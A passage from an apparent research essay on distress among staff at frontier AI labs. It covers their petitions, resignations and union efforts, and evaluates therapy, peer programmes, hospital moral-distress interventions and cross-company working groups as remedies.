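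But a letter can be useful even if signing it carries little risk. Companies that have publicly supported tools for slowing down will find it somewhat harder to lobby against them. The signers learned that hundreds of people at rival labs would say the same thing under their own names, and the organisers gained a list of people to contact about a harder request. Some signers later took much larger risks. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, and Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind. The letter may not have encouraged them, since people willing to take large risks are also likely to take small ones.

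The best evidence that workers have power would be a company making a sacrifice its leaders had previously resisted. No company has clearly done so because of the July letter. In September, the heads of several labs called for a slowdown, but by then they had also seen the Hugging Face break-in and the public reaction to Coxon. The US government does not seem to have announced the international effort that the signers asked for.

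### Joint action since September 2026

Much of what staff have done together since Coxon resigned has been less formal than a petition. OpenAI staff say they pushed the company towards accepting regulation, and Curi reports that it backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits. A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives have to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep their best researchers.

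OpenAI gave up more by making these changes than by endorsing a letter, so the changes are better evidence that staff have influence. But executives had other reasons to make them. Sources close to the companies told Curi that some regulation now seemed inevitable and companies were trying to shape it. It is also easier to persuade a company to support an audit than to give up a model. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell what it would have done if its researchers had not spoken up.

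DeepMind staff have organised over their right to criticise the company. Liguori resigned because she thought its military contracts didn't require enough human control over decisions to kill. She then published her employment contract, which banned her for life from disparaging DeepMind. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes how dozens of employees took part in a discussion group about the clause, which some compared to George Orwell's *1984*. One said that even if a court wouldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

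Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google said it did not apply the restriction to former employees and had already changed the contracts of new ones, but researchers wanted it to amend the old contracts too. Steinhorn reports that the company was considering this by 1 December, and she credits Liguori's campaign. One person's resignation had given colleagues something specific to discuss and ask for. Google would also lose little by changing the clause, just as it had lost little by ending its part in Maven.

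DeepMind's London staff are also still campaigning for a union. Two organisers told Steinhorn they had taken some inspiration from Serbia's student movement, which had no single leader. Without a single leader, a campaign is harder for a company to stop by firing or promoting one person. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that another union, Prospect, will be able to recruit inside Google's British offices after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

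One organiser thought fear of extinction might start a similar movement in the United States, and said some employees were warming to the idea even at Anthropic, where staff are unusually loyal to their chief executive. Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies "cannot afford strikes" because their models need constant maintenance, but added that she was not saying a strike was close. No frontier lab's staff appear to have gone on strike, or jointly refused to train a model, because they feared a catastrophe.

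## What relieves the strain, and at what price

Therapy might help a worried engineer at a frontier lab sleep after she loses an argument over a training run, but the run would still go ahead. Her lab could address the cause by giving her a way to delay the run. Researchers have tested many more ways of helping people cope than ways of removing what distresses them.

### When the client has already weighed the evidence

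Greenberg told 80,000 Hours that the usual exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy, listing the evidence for and against a worry, doesn't help people who have already done so and still think AI is dangerous. A therapist can leave that belief alone and question what the client does about it. Greenberg has a friend who is terrified of flying but flies regularly. The friend checks the weather constantly and cancels if it looks doubtful, so he learns from each safe flight only that flying is safe for people who check the weather, and his fear never fades. An engineer who reads every new post about AI may keep her own fear going in the same way. AI may be far more dangerous than flying, but her checking doesn't make anyone safer. Greenberg guesses that at least 97% of the time, a worrying article just reminds people of a danger they already knew about.

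Two small trials suggest that cognitive behavioral therapy can help people whose fear has a real basis. *Tailored internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for individuals experiencing psychological distress* (2023) randomly assigned 60 people distressed about climate change to eight weeks of online therapy or a waiting list. The treated group had clearly less depression, stress and climate distress afterward, but not significantly less anxiety. *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Psychological Distress Associated With the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports moderate to large benefits among 52 people in the summer of 2020. People on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which may exaggerate the benefits. Nobody seems to have run a similar trial with people who fear AI, including those who build it.

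### Acceptance, rest and self-worth

Greenberg recommends acceptance. His example is a patient who will probably die within a year but could improve the odds by doing everything right. The patient can stop fighting the thought of death and still take the treatment. A patient in denial might skip the treatment, and the thought would keep coming back anyway.

Some people don't want to be less afraid, because strong fear seems to them the right response to a great danger. Rodriguez felt this way, so Greenberg borrowed an idea from the therapist David Burns and asked her to imagine a magic dial that sets how much fear she feels. She said she would turn it way down, but not to zero. She still thought the danger was just as great, but she had changed her mind about how much fear was useful.

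He advises deciding in advance where to get news, and subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day. Someone who works on AI needs more than that, but could choose a few reliable sources and ignore the rest, trusting those few to report anything important. He also thinks people often rest badly. They scroll through social media to relax and come away more tense, or feel guilty and replace the scrolling with work. A walk or a call to a friend would be more restful.

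In Greenberg's survey, people who had tried therapy, medication or talking to friends and family were especially likely to say they helped. He suggests telling relatives how the work feels rather than arguing about whether AI is dangerous. An engineer who can't tell her husband about a confidential test could still tell him that something at work has frightened her.

Relieving guilt takes more care. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), the therapist Hannah Boettcher says that people who try to do the most good possible always fall short and then conclude that they are inadequate. She wants to "decouple the scorecard from our worthiness". Another therapist, Tim LeBon, says guilt can be useful, whereas shame makes people hide and keeps them from getting help.

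Both mainly discussed people who fear they do too little good. An engineer may instead fear she is doing harm, and she could be right. A therapist can help her stop feeling worthless without deciding whether her work is wrong, but also talking her out of her guilt would come close to telling her that her work isn't wrong.

### Peer groups and the eight extra hours

Rethink Wellbeing runs an online programme called the CBT Lab for people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others. Groups of about half a dozen meet for 90 minutes a week for eight weeks, and again in week 12. A trained volunteer leads each group, and a clinical psychologist supervises the programme. Including reading and practice, the programme takes four or five hours a week. It is currently free, apart from a refundable deposit.

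Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program*, evaluated 218 participants from 2023 to 2025. Over 12 weeks, their average score on a 0-to-24 depression questionnaire fell from about 9 to about 7, both of which usually count as mild. Anxiety also fell, but the drop was statistically significant only in 2025. The evaluation had no untreated comparison group. People tend to join such programmes when they feel unusually bad, so many would have felt better 12 weeks later anyway.

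The provider also advertises a productivity gain equal to about eight extra working hours a week. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* explains the calculation for 2024. Participants worked 2.7 hours a week more on average and rated themselves about 19% more productive, which the provider counted as another 5.2 hours. About two-thirds of the gain is thus self-rated. The average also covers only 48 of the 59 people who started, and would fall to about 6.4 hours if the other 11 gained nothing. Working longer is also a questionable benefit for people whose most common complaint, in Greenberg's survey, was that they couldn't switch off.

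The CBT Lab is the closest anyone has come to testing a treatment on worried technologists. Staff from a government AI safety institute took part in the provider's 2024 programmes, but the published results cover effective altruists in general, and nothing suggests that many of them built models at frontier labs.

### What hospitals have tried

Hospitals have tried to reduce moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do but being prevented from doing it, mostly through classes and discussion. In ethics consultation, staff who disagree about a patient's care call in a specialist to help them work through the disagreement. In debriefing, staff meet after a hard case to talk about it.

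*Interventions to mitigate moral distress* (Morley, Field and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 papers. Seven reported a statistically significant reduction in moral distress, eight did not, and one reported only participants' comments. The risk of bias was high, partly because most studies had no comparison group and the researchers often seemed to have delivered the programme themselves. In one of the better studies, 30 intensive care nurses in Iran took 12 hours of classes on moral distress, and another 30 took a two-hour session that didn't cover how to manage it. The first group reported less distress afterwards, but the ten extra hours of attention may have helped as much as the content.

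A larger review came out in September 2026. Lang-Illievich, Danninger and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to Address Moral Distress in Nurses and Other Healthcare Professionals*, found 32 studies, 21 of which measured moral distress directly and gave usable results:

| Study design | Studies | Reported a significant reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 4 | 2 |
| Comparison group, not randomised | 5 | 1 |
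| No comparison group | 12 | 5 |
| Total | 21 | 8 |

The eight studies that found a reduction tested education, ethics consultation and one mindfulness programme. Of the other 13, eight found no significant change, four had mixed results and one found an increase. Neither of the two debriefing programmes in the review reported a reduction. Studies with good results are more likely to be published, so the programmes may work less well than these figures suggest.

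Only one of the 32 programmes mainly tried to prevent the distress, by letting nurses request a palliative care consultation on their own authority. A lab could similarly let any engineer request an outside safety test without her manager's approval. The nursing policy had no reported reduction in distress, but Lang-Illievich and colleagues stress that such changes are under-tested rather than ineffective.

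Yet *When Ethics Hurts*, a review of moral distress among emergency nurses, found that papers most often proposed organisational remedies such as safe staffing levels. A class is easier to study, because a researcher can run one on a single ward within a few months without asking managers to give up any authority. Nobody seems to have tested any of these measures on moral distress at an AI lab.

### Being heard when nothing follows

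The management scholar Amy Edmondson studied psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes, ask for help or disagree without colleagues thinking less of them. In 1999 she reported that among 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety learned more from their errors, and teams that learned more performed better. She had earlier found that hospital units with better leadership reported more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were less afraid to mention them. A lab whose staff raise many concerns may therefore be healthier than one whose staff raise none.

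Psychological safety depends on how people treat someone who speaks up, not on whether they act on what she says. Kokotajlo described OpenAI's leaders as listening, agreeing and doing nothing, and a team with leaders like that could still score well on Edmondson's scale.

In 1990, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether speaking up feels worthwhile when it can't change anything. They gave students a task with a target. Some students could comment before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who commented afterwards thought it fairer than those who couldn't comment did. A manager who invites comments on a launch she has already approved may therefore calm her team without changing her plans.

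The effect may not last. Robert Folger and colleagues found in 1979 that having a say could backfire once participants learned that a peer also thought the outcome unfair. These were brief experiments with little at stake, but they suggest that a worried team might accept being heard and then ignored until its members learn that their colleagues also think it unfair. A lab could do better by promising a written answer to each concern, with reasons and a date for any action.

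### Working groups across companies

In an online discussion of mental health in AI safety, someone from another safety-critical industry described regular meetings of people responsible for similar problems at different companies. They compared technical problems and how each company had interpreted them, without revealing commercial secrets. These weren't support groups, but the commenter had felt less alone with difficult safety issues because others were struggling with the same ones.

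The American nuclear industry has a much more formal version. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect members' plants and shares lessons from accidents. Operators had a strong reason to help one another, since an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. They also rarely competed for the same customers. AI labs have the same reason to help one another, but a lab that shares a test result revealing a danger may also show its rivals how it built its model.

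A working group could both ease isolation and improve the work, which therapy can't do. But it would need clear rules on what members may share. Mikita Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring when OpenAI dismissed him over sensitive information. Without written permission from employers, engineers might find such meetings more frightening than working alone. There seems to be no study of whether these groups reduce strain in any industry.

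### Whether relief keeps people quiet

An engineer who learns to sleep well before a training run she thinks is wrong may stop asking her lab to delay it. Her therapy would also cost the lab far less than a delay. Distress can be a reasonable response to a bad situation, and Morley and colleagues consider eliminating moral distress both impossible and undesirable. Vercammen, Oswald and Lawrance (2023), in *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions*, similarly note that climate distress is associated with worse wellbeing but can also prompt people to act.

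Higher productivity could be harmful too. In the earlier replaceability example, a year of an engineer's work added 100 in a billion to the chance that everyone dies. If she became 19% more productive at the same work, she might add another 19 in a billion. The same improvement in someone who tests models for danger would be welcome.

One reply is that exhausted people act less and judge worse. About half of Greenberg's respondents said their difficulties harmed their effectiveness at least moderately. Persuading colleagues to sign a petition takes time and patience, and someone who has barely slept may send an angry message that makes her easier to dismiss. Distress also does not reliably lead people to act. In Darley and Latané's seizure experiment, many of the students who did not get help were trembling.

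Another reply is that people can be calm without agreeing with their employer. Greenberg compares people who fear extinction to a warrior whose whole community may be wiped out, and who is more likely to lose if he goes into battle terrified. An engineer who is less afraid of her manager, or of being unemployed, may find it easier to object or resign. In a testimonial that Rethink Wellbeing published, a doctoral student in technical AI safety credits the CBT Lab with helping them make "a very scary, big but good career decision", though providers choose favourable testimonials.

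The climate trial offers a little evidence on this dispute, because it also measured how much people did for the environment. Treated participants were less distressed than those on the waiting list, but the amount they did for the environment was not significantly different. With only 30 people in each group, the trial could have missed a sizeable drop in activity. Opposing a launch might also put someone's job at risk, unlike recycling or eating less meat. A trial at a frontier lab would need to record whether treated staff still raised concerns six months later. Someone other than the employer should run it, since staff might not tell the lab's own researchers that they were thinking of leaving.
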